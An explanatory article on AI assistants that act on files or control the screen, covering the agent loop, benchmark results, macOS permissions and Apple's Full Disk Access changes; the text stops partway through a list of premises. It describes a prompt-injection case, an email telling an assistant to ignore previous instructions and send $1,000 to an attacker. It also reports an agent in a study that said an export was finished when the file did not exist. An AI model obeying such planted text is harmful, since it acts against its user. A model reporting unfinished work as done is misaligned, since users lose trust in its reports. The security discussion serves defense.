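# AI assistants that work on your files and AI assistants that control your screen: permissions, security and oversight

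## What file-level and screen-controlling assistants are

An AI assistant that works on a personal computer combines a language model with software that can act on the machine. The model alone takes in text and images and produces text, so it can explain how to rename a file but can't rename one. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turn a model into an *agent*, a system that works towards a goal over many steps. They do this by attaching tools to the model and running it repeatedly until the work is done.

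Such an agent can act in two main ways. A *file-level assistant* reads and writes stored files and runs commands or code on them. A *screen-controlling assistant* looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, which vendors usually call "computer use". The split follows an older one between the command-line interface (CLI), where people type text commands, and the graphical user interface (GUI), where they work with windows, buttons and menus. Most products of late 2026 can act in both ways and may switch between them during a job.

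An assistant may need both file access and screen control to complete a single office task. Suppose an employee has a folder of 120 scanned receipts. She wants to rename each file by purchase date, total the amounts in a spreadsheet, and enter the expense claim in her employer's accounting program. The renaming and the spreadsheet require only file access. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists almost the same jobs among its example uses: making an expense report from a folder of receipts, and batch renaming files to a year-month-day pattern. The accounting program, however, has no *connector*, which is a direct programmatic link between an assistant and a service such as Gmail or Slack. The assistant therefore has to enter the claim through the program's on-screen forms, as the employee would.

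### The agent loop

Both kinds of assistant run on the same mechanism. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how it works in Codex, the OpenAI coding agent he helps build. The software around the model, called the *harness*, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the location of the agent's working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to perform some action. If the model returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the user with no tool call in it.

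Bolin follows one request through the loop. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md. The model first responds with a tool call containing a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt. The model can then make a tool call to edit the file. Some steps later, it outputs a message saying it has added the diagram, and control returns to the user.

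A tool call is only text in a fixed format. Codex's tool for running commands has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model fills in these fields and the harness runs the command, so the harness can refuse a request or show it to the user first. This is also true when the model runs on the user's own computer instead of in a data centre. As Shivam (2026) points out in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, the agent software determines which tools exist and what they can reach. A local model can't touch any files without tools, but a file tool and a command tool let it do a great deal.

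The prompt also grows with every step. Codex resends the whole conversation each time it queries the model, and Bolin notes that a single user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's description of its own coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost in the process. If the employee starts by asking for a separate total for hotel bills, that instruction may be lost by the ninetieth receipt. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

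Whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's own words, which makes *prompt injection* possible. In this attack, someone plants instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that it acts for someone other than its user. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of her emails, one of which tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000 to an attacker's account. A scanned receipt could also contain such instructions.

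### One step on files, one step on the screen

A file-level assistant needs only a few basic actions: list a folder, read a file, write a file and run a command. On the receipts, it might begin by listing the folder, which contains 120 files with names like scan_0001.pdf. It then opens the first scan, and the model picks out the date, the shop and the amount. After doing this for every scan, it can write a short script to rename the files and run it with one command. Two receipts from the same day would end up with the same name, so the script has to add a number to the second. The assistant can then list the folder again to check whether there are still 120 files. It creates the spreadsheet by writing another file, with a formula at the bottom for the total. Anthropic describes work in Claude Code as this kind of cycle, in which the agent gathers context, acts and then verifies the result,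 with the phases blending into one another.

A screen-controlling assistant runs the same loop with different tools. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model. The model works out what is on the screen and produces a tool call to click at a chosen position or type something. The harness carries out the call and takes a new screenshot, which starts the next step. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex App Computer Use* (2026) describes this process in Codex, where the app captures the window of the program it is operating, the model reasons about the picture, and the app sends mouse clicks, keystrokes and clipboard operations to that window.

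The first screenshot of the accounting program might show a main window with a "New claim" button. The model gives the button's position, the harness clicks it, and the second screenshot shows an empty form. The harness then clicks the box marked "Total" and types the figure, and the model checks another screenshot to see whether the figure went into the right box. These steps repeat until the form is full and only "Submit" is left to click.

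An assistant can control a screen in the background while the user keeps using the computer. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that on macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and generally waits if the user is in the middle of typing. Claude asks before the first task in a session that needs the full screen. Users can change the setting if they prefer to have it take over the screen.

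Anthropic also divides Claude's tools, for both files and the screen, into *read tools*, which bring content in, and *write tools*, which change something. Taking a screenshot or opening an email inbox counts as reading. Clicking on the screen, deleting a file or running a command counts as writing. The company treats write tools as riskier because a mistaken action does damage that a mistaken read does not. Reading is also risky, because planted instructions get in that way.

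### Connector first, then browser, then screen

Screen control looks like the more powerful method, since in principle it can operate any program a person can. The vendors nonetheless steer work away from it where they can. Anthropic gives an explicit order for Claude:

1. If a connector exists for the service, Claude uses it.
2. If there is no connector, Claude may work in a web browser, either one built into the Claude desktop app or the user's own Chrome.
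3. Failing that, Claude operates the screen directly.

Anthropic prefers connectors because, it says, they are the fastest and most reliable path. By its account, pulling messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while using Slack on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Screen control has been a fallback in Cowork and Claude Code since Anthropic added it in March 2026, when The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* described it that way.

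OpenAI gives similar advice without a three-step ranking. *Computer Use*, a guide for Codex users, recommends a dedicated plugin, if the program has one, or a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a common standard for linking models to tools and data. The guide recommends screen control only when Codex has to inspect or operate the program visually. *Use your computer with Codex* adds tasks in ordinary programs that have no plugin, which is the employee's situation.

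The browser sits in the middle because an assistant there reads pages, clicks and fills in forms, much like a screen-controlling one, but can act only on web pages, not on every program on the computer. If the employer offered a web version of the accounting program, Claude could enter the claim there. The program in the example runs only on the desktop, so Claude has to control the screen.

Anthropic's ranking doesn't cover local files. Claude reads and writes them in the folders the user has connected, so the renaming and the spreadsheet involve none of the three steps. Anthropic says Claude "typically" prioritises the fastest method, so the ranking is more a default than a guarantee. In Codex, a user can go straight to screen control by typing "@Computer" or the name of an app in the request.

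### Products in late 2026

Anthropic has two products that act on files. Claude Code was first aimed at programmers, and its basic form runs in a terminal, the window where people type commands. Anthropic says Claude can run any command the user could run there, although the permission settings determine which ones it must ask about first. Claude Cowork uses the same underlying software for office work, without a terminal. Both can also control the screen through the Claude desktop app on macOS and Windows, but this feature is still in beta and limited to individual paid plans. Anthropic is now merging Cowork into the ordinary Claude chat, so the separate name is disappearing for many users.

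Cowork's sessions now run mainly in the cloud. Anthropic runs Claude's code and commands in an isolated environment on its own servers, and Claude reaches files on the user's computer through the desktop app. The session continues if the employee closes her laptop, but Claude can't fetch another receipt until the laptop is awake and the app is open. Files that Claude opens on her computer go to Anthropic's servers for processing.

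The isolated environment is a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on what a program can read, change or contact. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* describes one that limits an app's access to files, network connections and hardware, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the app can do less damage. Cowork's sandbox confines the code that Claude runs on the servers. When Claude clicks and types on the user's own screen, no sandbox separates it from the programs there.

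OpenAI similarly merged its Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026. The combined app offers Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks and Codex for software development. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over a million of them for something other than software development. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that file-level agents had spread well beyond programmers by mid-2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Work can use local files and desktop programs only in the desktop app, with the user's permission. On the web and on phones, it runs in the cloud and can't directly access files on the user's computer. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reported that Codex gained screen control on the Mac in April 2026 and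 on Windows in May.

Meta took another approach with Muse, a personal agent it launched in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each user's Muse runs in its own *virtual machine* in the cloud, with its own browser. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own operating system. Programs inside it normally can't reach the real computer's files or other virtual machines on the same computer, which makes it a strong form of sandbox. A Mac app released within days of the launch lets Muse work outside the virtual machine, on the user's own computer. According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI agent can now get things done across your Mac*, Muse can work there with files and folders, as well as Messages, Calendar, Notes and Mail. For instance, it can finish a half-completed form with details from the user's files.

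OpenClaw is agent software that people install on their own computers. Its Windows setup, as Shivam describes it, offers three levels of access. "Read-only" lets the agent see the screen and information about the device but run no commands. "Standard" adds running commands and editing files, and "Full access" adds the camera, the location and control of the browser. These levels don't correspond exactly to the division between files and screen, since even an OpenClaw agent that can't change anything can see the screen.

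Shivam reported in October 2026 that Microsoft was developing two Windows 11 features for AI assistants. With the first, separate *agent accounts*, an assistant would no longer have to act under the signed-in user's account. It would start with limited permissions and gain access only to what the user explicitly provides. The second, the *agent workspace*, would give the assistant a separate environment to work in, with limited access to what the user is doing on the desktop.

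## How acting on files differs from acting through the screen

An assistant can rename a file with a command or by clicking on its name in a folder window, and the result is the same. *OS-Helix* (2026), a project that trains agents to do both, describes the two as "complementary ways of changing the same digital state". File-level and screen-controlling assistants therefore differ in what each action specifies, what feedback they get, and what they can reach.

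### Action, feedback and reach

A file-level action specifies the file it will change. The command to rename a receipt contains the old and new names, and a request to write a file contains the path and the new content. Someone who can read commands can therefore tell what the action will do before it runs.

A click specifies only a position on the screen. In *CUA-Master* (2026), another project that trains agents on both routes, a click consists of two coordinates, each from 0 to 1,000. Clicking the same coordinates could press "Save draft" on one form and "Submit" on another. A typing action specifies the text but not the box it will go into. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that what a click means also depends on timing, window layout and hidden application state. They describe the choice between structured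 calls and the screen as a trade-off between "explicit semantics and interface coverage".

A command can also do far more than a click. *OpenGCUA* (2026) notes that commands and scripts can contain loops, branches and variables. A script of a few lines can therefore rename 120 receipts in one action, or misname them all if it contains a mistake.

The feedback also differs. A command returns text: its output, any error messages, and an exit code, which is normally zero if the program reports success. A click returns a new screenshot. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on how to control agents, calls screenshots "perceptually richer" and command output "epistemically cleaner".

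Some evidence suggests that screenshots hide mistakes. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 desktop tasks, along with programs that check the result by reading the application's data. They also had people judge 120 finished runs. The checking programs matched the human verdicts on 113 of them, while a language model that used the agent's recorded steps and screenshots matched on only 95. The model typically missed errors that were tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. It was judging another agent's work, but an agent that checks its own screenshots faces much the same difficulty.

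Text feedback has limits too. Wang and colleagues describe agents that receive an error code and carry on with the next command. An exit code of zero means only that the program reported no error, not that the assistant chose the right file.

An assistant that controls the screen can work with anything that has a window, while one that works on files is limited to data its tools can read. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) counts this wider reach as the main strength of screen control, because a program's developer doesn't have to provide any special access.

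Some information never appears in a window, however. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android phones, mentions notification logs and background processes, which commands can read. The study's command-line agents, which received only text, could not do some tasks, such as transcribing receipts from photos. The file-level assistant in the receipts example can do this because its harness passes the scans to a model that reads images. Whether an assistant can read a file thus depends on its harness and model as well as on the file.

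### Hard cases

An assistant that runs a script to move the mouse and press keys is controlling the screen, even though the tool call is a command and so looks like file-level work. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes every action through a single tool for running commands. To click, the model writes a line or two of Python that moves the pointer. This counts as screen control because the code specifies a screen position, the agent learns the outcome from a screenshot, and it can act on anything that has a window.

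An assistant that controls the screen can also open a terminal window with the mouse and type commands into it. It sees the results as a picture of text, but its commands refer to files by name and can reach everything that a file-level assistant's commands could. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a tidier version, in which the agent issues a named command and the surrounding software may type it into the program's window.

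Accessibility data also makes the two approaches harder to tell apart. Operating systems hold text descriptions of buttons and boxes, mainly so that screen readers can speak them aloud. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) lets an agent refer to a screen element by these descriptions instead of by position, and returns a list of what changed. This makes the actions and feedback more like those of file work, but the agent still has the access that controlling the screen gives it.

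An assistant's reach determines what it could damage or leak, and the form of its actions determines how well a user could judge them in advance. When these features support different conclusions, the one that matters depends on the question.

An assistant that opens expenses.xlsx in a spreadsheet program and edits it by mouse is still controlling the screen, even though a stored file changes in the end. It clicks on cells, checks screenshots of them, and depends on the program to write the file. Until the program saves, the change may exist only in the program's memory. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the audio editor Audacity where an agent created three labels correctly, clicked through an export window and reported that it had finished, but the exported file didn't exist. Listing the folder would have shown that the file was missing.

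Finally, an assistant may edit a file that another program is using. The edit has all three features of file-level work, but its effects spread beyond the file. If the spreadsheet is already open, the window may keep showing the old figures, and a user who saves from that window can overwrite the assistant's changes. When Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents both routes into 16 desktop programs in *CUA-Universe*, they dealt with this by adding small adapters that refresh a window after an edit from outside. A cloud sync service such as Dropbox or OneDrive can also copy the new version to other devices and to colleagues who share the folder. The assistant cannot detect any of these effects from the exit code of its original command.

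### A matched test of the two routes

Comparisons between agents that work on files and agents that control the screen are hard to interpret if the two get different tasks. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving both kinds of agent the same goals and starting states. They took 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including spreadsheets, slides, audio editing and technical drawing, and rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired outcome. The same programs checked the final results for both, and a run passed only if it satisfied every check.

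The screen-controlling agents could click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents used CLI-Anything, an open-source project that supplies ready-made commands, called skills, for each application.

The best screen-controlling agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks and averaged 456 seconds per task. The best command-line agent, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2% but averaged only 188 seconds. Results varied widely by type of task. The screen agent passed 88.2% of web tasks, compared with 35.3% for the command-line agent. The command-line agent did better on text documents, passing 64.1% compared with the screen agent's 51.3%.

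One task was to create a four-page diagram with named shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly, while the screen-controlling agents ran out of steps partway through. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project. The screen-controlling agents succeeded by using the program's menus, but the available commands couldn't reliably create the labels.

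Zhou and colleagues sorted 80 failed runs from the best agent on each route by cause. On the command line, 93.8% of the failures came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. On the screen, 61.3% came from mistakes in carrying out a sequence of steps, such as skipping a confirmation, and 38.7% from not finding the right menu or button. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two screen categories often overlap.

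They then tested both explanations. For 176 screen tasks, they added step-by-step directions with menu paths and button names. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, evidently because the agent had less searching to do, but the pass rate barely changed, from 59.7% to 60.2%.

Repairing the commands made a much larger difference. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. To repair them, Codex read the checking programs and added whatever was missing, until the commands could in principle satisfy every check. The pass rate of the GPT-5.5 agent rose to 69.3%, and its time fell to 163 seconds. This result can't be fairly compared with the screen agent's 59.1%, because the repairs relied on knowing how the tasks would be marked. The paper presents it as an upper bound. It does show that the original commands limited the model. Even so, the repaired commands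 did not improve results on web tasks, and the pass rate on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7%.

The biggest limitation here is that the command-line agents' instructions forbade them to change a task's files directly, whether with Python, ordinary text-editing commands or the harness's own file-writing tool. If no ready-made command existed, they had to declare the task infeasible. One task asked for new labels on four objects in a FreeCAD drawing, and the agent gave up because the supplied command failed to read the file. A FreeCAD file is a zip archive with a readable XML document inside, so an agent that was free to write code could probably have changed the labels there. Products like Claude Code and Cowork work by writing such code. The 48.2% therefore measures performance with a particular set of commands and is only weak evidence of how an unrestricted file-level assistant would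 perform.

### Agents that may write their own code

OpenComputer comes closer to that, comparing the routes on 343 of its tasks, from 14 applications that Wei and colleagues judged suitable for the command line. The command-line agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could use Python and ordinary commands on files as well as the CLI-Anything skills. It passed 67.2% of the tasks in an average of 141 seconds. The same model working through the screen passed 73.0% in 622 seconds, and GPT-5.4 on the screen passed 75.2% in 288 seconds.

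Both studies include comparisons in which the same model used each route, which removes one source of confusion:

| Study | Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command line | Time by screen | Time by command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, no direct file edits | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Zhou and colleagues, no direct file edits | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
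| Zhou and colleagues, no direct file edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| Wei and colleagues, direct file edits allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% | 622 s | 141 s |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the command line trailed the screen by 24 percentage points when the agent could not edit files directly, and by 6 points when it could. Freedom to write code would be expected to narrow the gap, but it may not explain the whole change because the task sets differ. The command line was faster in every row, but how much faster is uncertain because the same model took 245 seconds on the screen in one study and 622 in the other.

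The two findings that the screen is more accurate are also not independent. The research groups overlap, and Zhou and colleagues built their tasks from OpenComputer's, which Wei and colleagues had designed for agents that work through the screen. Tasks originally designed for work on files might well have favoured agents that act on files directly.

The phone study shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 kinds of task to suit the command line, such as deleting every file of one type or finding the three largest categories of expense. Three command-line agents passed between 60.7% and 68.9% of the tasks, while three screen-controlling agents passed between 22.2% and 33.3%. The command-line agents also needed fewer steps, an average of 10.7 compared with 18.6.

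Part of that gap could come from the models, because the screen-controlling agents ran on open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the best command-line agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. But the same agents were also tested on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks designed around the touchscreen. Claude Code passed 71.8% of them and the best of the three screen agents passed 69.3%. Claude Code led by 2.5 points on these ordinary tasks and by almost 36 on the specially chosen ones. The models were the same in both tests, so most of the difference must come from the tasks.

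The results on the 45 tasks are still useful because many real jobs resemble them, such as renaming a folder of receipts and adding up the amounts. On bulk operations, the command-line agents passed 73% to 77% of tasks and the screen agents passed 33% to 57%. On totals and rankings, the command-line agents passed 80% to 83% and the screen agents passed 10% to 43%.

### When one agent has both routes

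Studies from autumn 2026 mostly test instead whether a screen-controlling agent improves if it can also run commands. Shi and colleagues tested this in September on 244 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 66.8% with the screen alone to 68.0% with both, and two other commercial models gained between 1 and 3 points. Commands reduced the number of steps more than they raised the success rate. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solved either way, it took about one and a half times as many steps with the screen alone. With commands added, its success rate rose from 83.0% to 91.5% in the spreadsheet program but fell slightly in the word processor.

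Chen and colleagues found that adding a command line lowered four agents' scores on OSWorld by between 2.5 and 11.5 points. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to choose between the command line and the screen. It scored 53.6% using 14 steps per task, while a version trained on the screen alone scored 50.4% using 22.

The two studies got opposite results with that same small model before training. When Chen and colleagues added commands, its score fell from 38.8% to 18.4%, while Shi and colleagues saw a rise from 21.7% to 24.6%. The difference in set-up is a likely reason. Shi and colleagues gave the model a separate tool with a list of commands for each program and told it where the file was. Chen and colleagues required it to send everything, including clicks, through the command tool. Adding commands seems to help only an agent that knows how to use them, and the harness can supply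 some of that knowledge.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, compared 1,496 runs and found no clear relationship between the share of commands in a run and its result. An agent that can use both commands and the screen can still fail at long jobs. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes one that passed 79.5% of the tasks in a checked version of OSWorld but fully completed only 13.9% in a newer version made up of long workflows.

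Strong models often choose commands over the screen without being told to. In a separate test of 160 mixed tasks by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could use either but used commands for every recorded action, and it scored highest of the six models tested. *CUAWright* (2026) cites a similar finding that recent frontier models increasingly prefer programmatic actions, even in a setting built for clicks. A user who expects to see an assistant work through windows may therefore have one that mostly writes code.

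All these pass rates come from studies published between May and September 2026. Newer models will probably score higher, but the reasons for the differences should still apply. File-level assistants do well when the data is readable and the same operation applies to many items, while screen-controlling assistants do well when the program already contains the procedure and no good command exists for it.

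### What this means for the receipts

Working on the files directly would speed up only the renaming part of the employee's job. Wei and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 16.5 seconds per step on the screen. At that rate, renaming the 120 receipts would take 33 minutes even if each took a single step, while a script would finish almost immediately. With either method, the model has to look at every scan to find the date and amount.

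Repetition also affects accuracy. Zhu and Cai show that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p^k*. By the same reasoning, an assistant that renames 120 files one at a time and gets each right 99% of the time would get them all right only about 30% of the time (0.99^120 ≈ 0.30). A script applies one rule to every file, so it tends to get the whole batch right or make the same mistake throughout, though it can't correct a date that the model misread.

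The spreadsheet is also better handled as a file. The assistant can write the formula for the total in the correct cell, then read the cell back as text. It might still look at the finished sheet on the screen, since a column too narrow to show its figures is easier to notice in a picture. The Qwen agent similarly processes data with commands and checks the final output on the screen.

The expense claim has to go through the accounting program's window, where the slowness matters much less. Filling in a form with ten boxes, at one step each, would take under three minutes. The employee could also watch it happen, which Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage of screen control. The main risks are that the assistant puts a figure in the wrong box or that the program never saves the claim. Before clicking "Submit", the assistant should compare the total on the form with the one in the spreadsheet,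 and afterwards it should reopen the claim to confirm it was saved.

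## What each kind of assistant is permitted to reach

An assistant needs access to one folder and one accounting program to do the receipts job. The employee may not be able to grant exactly that access, because operating systems and vendors offer preset permissions, some of them very broad.

The usual standard for judging an assistant's permissions is the principle of *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The main purpose is to limit damage, since a program can't accidentally ruin a file it can't reach.

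The principle is easiest to apply to a program with a fixed job. A backup program scans storage according to set rules, as Shivam notes, whereas an agent might look for an invoice, check an email, compare it with a spreadsheet and draft a reply. An assistant's job changes with every request, and so does the smallest set of privileges it needs. If the user grants access once and never revisits it, that access has to cover every job she will ever assign.

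### Ambient authority

Traditional file permissions make least privilege hard to achieve on a personal computer because they specify which users may open or change a file, but not which programs may. A program that the employee starts normally runs as her, so it can open any file she can. Access that a program has only because it runs as the user is called *ambient authority*.

What an assistant can reach can surprise people. In July 2026 a ChatGPT user complained that the Mac app had given the exact path of a local folder although it didn't have Full Disk Access, the macOS permission to read nearly everything on the computer. Sohail (2026), in *ChatGPT's Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*, quoted other Reddit users who thought this was normal. They said that any Mac program can see such locations unless something confines it, and that the new app was simply running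 commands. Their explanation didn't come from OpenAI, but it fits how file-level assistants work.

Apple has added a second layer of rules that apply to each program separately. Since macOS 10.15, programs have needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Microsoft plans instead to make the assistant a separate user with its own agent account.

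Apple's rules offer less protection against assistants that run in a terminal. A command-line tool has no window to ask for consent, so macOS attributes its requests to the program that launched it, usually Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* (2026) explains that giving Terminal Full Disk Access therefore gives it to every command tool that runs there. If the employee did this years ago for another tool, a file-level assistant she starts in Terminal today gets the same access.

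### Choosing a folder as a grant

Suppose the employee instead picks the receipts folder in an ordinary "Open" dialog. With one click, she tells the program which folder she means and gives it access to that folder, so the program doesn't need standing access to her other files.

A program may request the camera without the user knowing why, so macOS asks her for permission. When she picks a file in a dialog, she has already shown that she wants the program to use it. Apple calls this *user intent*, and The Eclectic Light Company's *A Guide to Catalina’s Privacy Protection* (2020) argues that asking for consent again would be absurd. The dialog also runs as a separate process, so only the user sees the list of files while she is choosing.

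Unlike choosing a single document, choosing a folder gives an app access to files the user never named. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: How locations are protected* (2026) demonstrates this with a small test app. The user picks a folder, and the app lists its contents, selects a text file at random and displays the beginning of it. macOS shows no consent prompt because it treats the choice of folder as intent to open whatever is inside.

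An app can also keep its access after the task is finished. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, Tsai, a Mac developer, discusses a finding that such access persists until the user resets the app's privacy settings with a command and restarts the computer. Until then, the settings window may list the app as blocked from that folder, or not list it at all. One commenter reported that the reset didn't work.

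### From one folder to the whole disk

An assistant with access to one folder can normally read every file in it, including files in subfolders and files added later. It can usually change or delete them too. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, complains that macOS has no read-only option, which would let users share data without worrying that a program might "mess it up".

macOS protects its listed folders only against reading. The Eclectic Light Company found that a program without consent to read Documents could still save a file there, provided the user's own file permissions allowed it. An assistant that can't look inside a folder might therefore still leave things in it, unless its own sandbox prevents that.

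Giving an assistant access to several folders adds the risk that it could carry material from one to another. It might copy figures from a private salary list into a folder that the employee shares with colleagues. Apple's consent prompts also cover large folders. Apple's *Allow apps to use your Documents folder* describes a prompt in which the user clicks "Allow" for Documents as a whole. If the receipts are in a subfolder there, the assistant can also reach her tax returns and letters.

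macOS unevenly protects the other folders where programs keep their data. According to Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the current system by default blocks programs from opening protected data that belongs to another developer's apps. The refusal can look like a missing file, so an assistant might wrongly report that the file doesn't exist. A developer quoted by Tsai in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that macOS 27 had extended similar protection to a hand-picked set of other programs, including Firefox.

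Full Disk Access includes access to data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings, according to Shivam. The backups may hold files that the user deleted long ago. ilsoftware.it's *macOS limita il Full Disk Access* adds that a program with this permission can change, delete and export data as well as read it, including data that belongs to other accounts on the same Mac. However, The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that Full Disk Access doesn't override traditional file permissions, so those also affect how much of a partner's account an assistant could open.

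A program can't switch on Full Disk Access for itself, but its makers can urge the user to do it. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reported that desktop agents such as OpenClaw and Muse often urge users to grant it. Some people prefer to run agents on a separate computer, which leaves much less for the agent to find.

### Programs and screenshots

A screen-controlling assistant needs permission to use programs. On a Mac this permission has two levels. First, macOS must let the assistant's app operate other apps, which the user allows in macOS 27.2 with a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access". According to Apple's description, quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), this access includes viewing and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, and controlling any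 app on the Mac.

The vendor may then add a narrower check of its own. Claude asks before it uses each program. Anthropic blocks some programs by default, such as trading and cryptocurrency platforms, and users can block others. This check comes from Anthropic, not from macOS 27.2, which allows an app with the switch turned on to control everything.

Once the employee approves the accounting program, the assistant can see and do whatever she can there. The permission covers both viewing and making changes, so the assistant may be able to read last year's claims, look up a colleague's bank details or withdraw a claim she has already submitted.

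An assistant that controls the screen can sometimes reach beyond the programs the user approved. For example, Anthropic says that a link Claude clicks in an email may open in Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. An assistant could presumably also use a program's "Open" dialog to open files from folders the user never shared, because macOS treats a choice made there as the user's intent. Apple seems aware of this kind of problem, since it requires permission for accessibility and automation features partly to keep them from getting around other protections.

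Screen capture only lets an assistant read, but it can read anything on the screen, whichever folder it came from. That could include an open contract from a private folder, or a message from the employee's manager that pops up while the assistant is working. Anthropic warns that screenshots can contain private information about other people, who had no part in the decision to allow screen capture. Codex captures a single window, which leaves out the rest of the desktop, but the accounting window may still show colleagues' names and expenses.

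Many ordinary programs also need permission to capture the screen, sometimes only to find where buttons are, so users get used to granting it. TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) described a test version of macOS that asked users to renew this permission every week. The article argued that the constant prompts would make people less attentive to security.

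### Apple's change to Full Disk Access

Apple announced on 2 October 2026 that granting Full Disk Access would in future require "very explicit user action". The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* linked the announcement to complaints about Meta's Muse. A journalist had accused Muse of reading private messages without permission, and Meta defended it as strictly opt-in. Apple didn't name Muse. It wrote that the risks of such access would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous.

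Apple's announcement left most of the design unspecified and gave no release date. As Shivam noted, Apple didn't say whether "explicit" meant another confirmation, a password or a warning about particular kinds of data.

The details appeared on 16 November in a test version, macOS 27.3 beta 2. When a user adds a program to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant access to everything, she has to click "Bypass System Protections", approve each type of data separately, turn the access on and enter her password. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes some of the items she must approve, including "View Hidden and Recently Deleted Photos".

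Apple also split the permission for controlling other programs in two, one for assistive technology and another, "System & App Protection Override", for automation tools. Users can limit the second to certain programs, so that a tool may operate Mail but not Messages. According to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), they can also make a program ask each time, and an indicator appears while one program controls another. Some early testers found the indicator annoying because they couldn't dismiss it.

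None of this had reached ordinary users by early December. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reported a third public test version, with the final release expected later that month.

The most useful change in the beta is probably the default button, which makes choosing folders easier than granting access to everything. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that people will apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use, and until now the easy fix for a blocked program has been to give it access to the whole disk.

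The design still has gaps. Existing grants stay in force, so an assistant that got Full Disk Access in September keeps it without the user seeing the new warnings. To narrow the grant, the user has to remove the program from the list and add it again. Tsai points out that a program can't declare to macOS which folders it needs or check which ones it received, so the user has to work out which folders to grant from the developer's instructions.

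Developers have also criticised the warnings themselves. ifun.de's *macOS 27.3* reports on a blog post by Wojciech Kulik, who counted nine clicks to grant the new override permission. Kulik objects that the dialogs mix what a program is allowed to do with what it might achieve by misuse. For example, they warn about personal files and bank websites, although the permission gives no direct access to protected files. Apple may be warning about what a program could reach by operating other programs. That is a realistic concern for an AI assistant, but the same warning seems excessive for a tool that only rearranges windows.

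### Does choosing a folder mean consenting?

After something goes wrong, a vendor or an employer might argue that the user chose the folder, so she consented to what the assistant did in it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The user deliberately chose this folder for the assistant.
2. Choosing a folder gives the assistant access to everything in it.
3. The user understood what that access covered.
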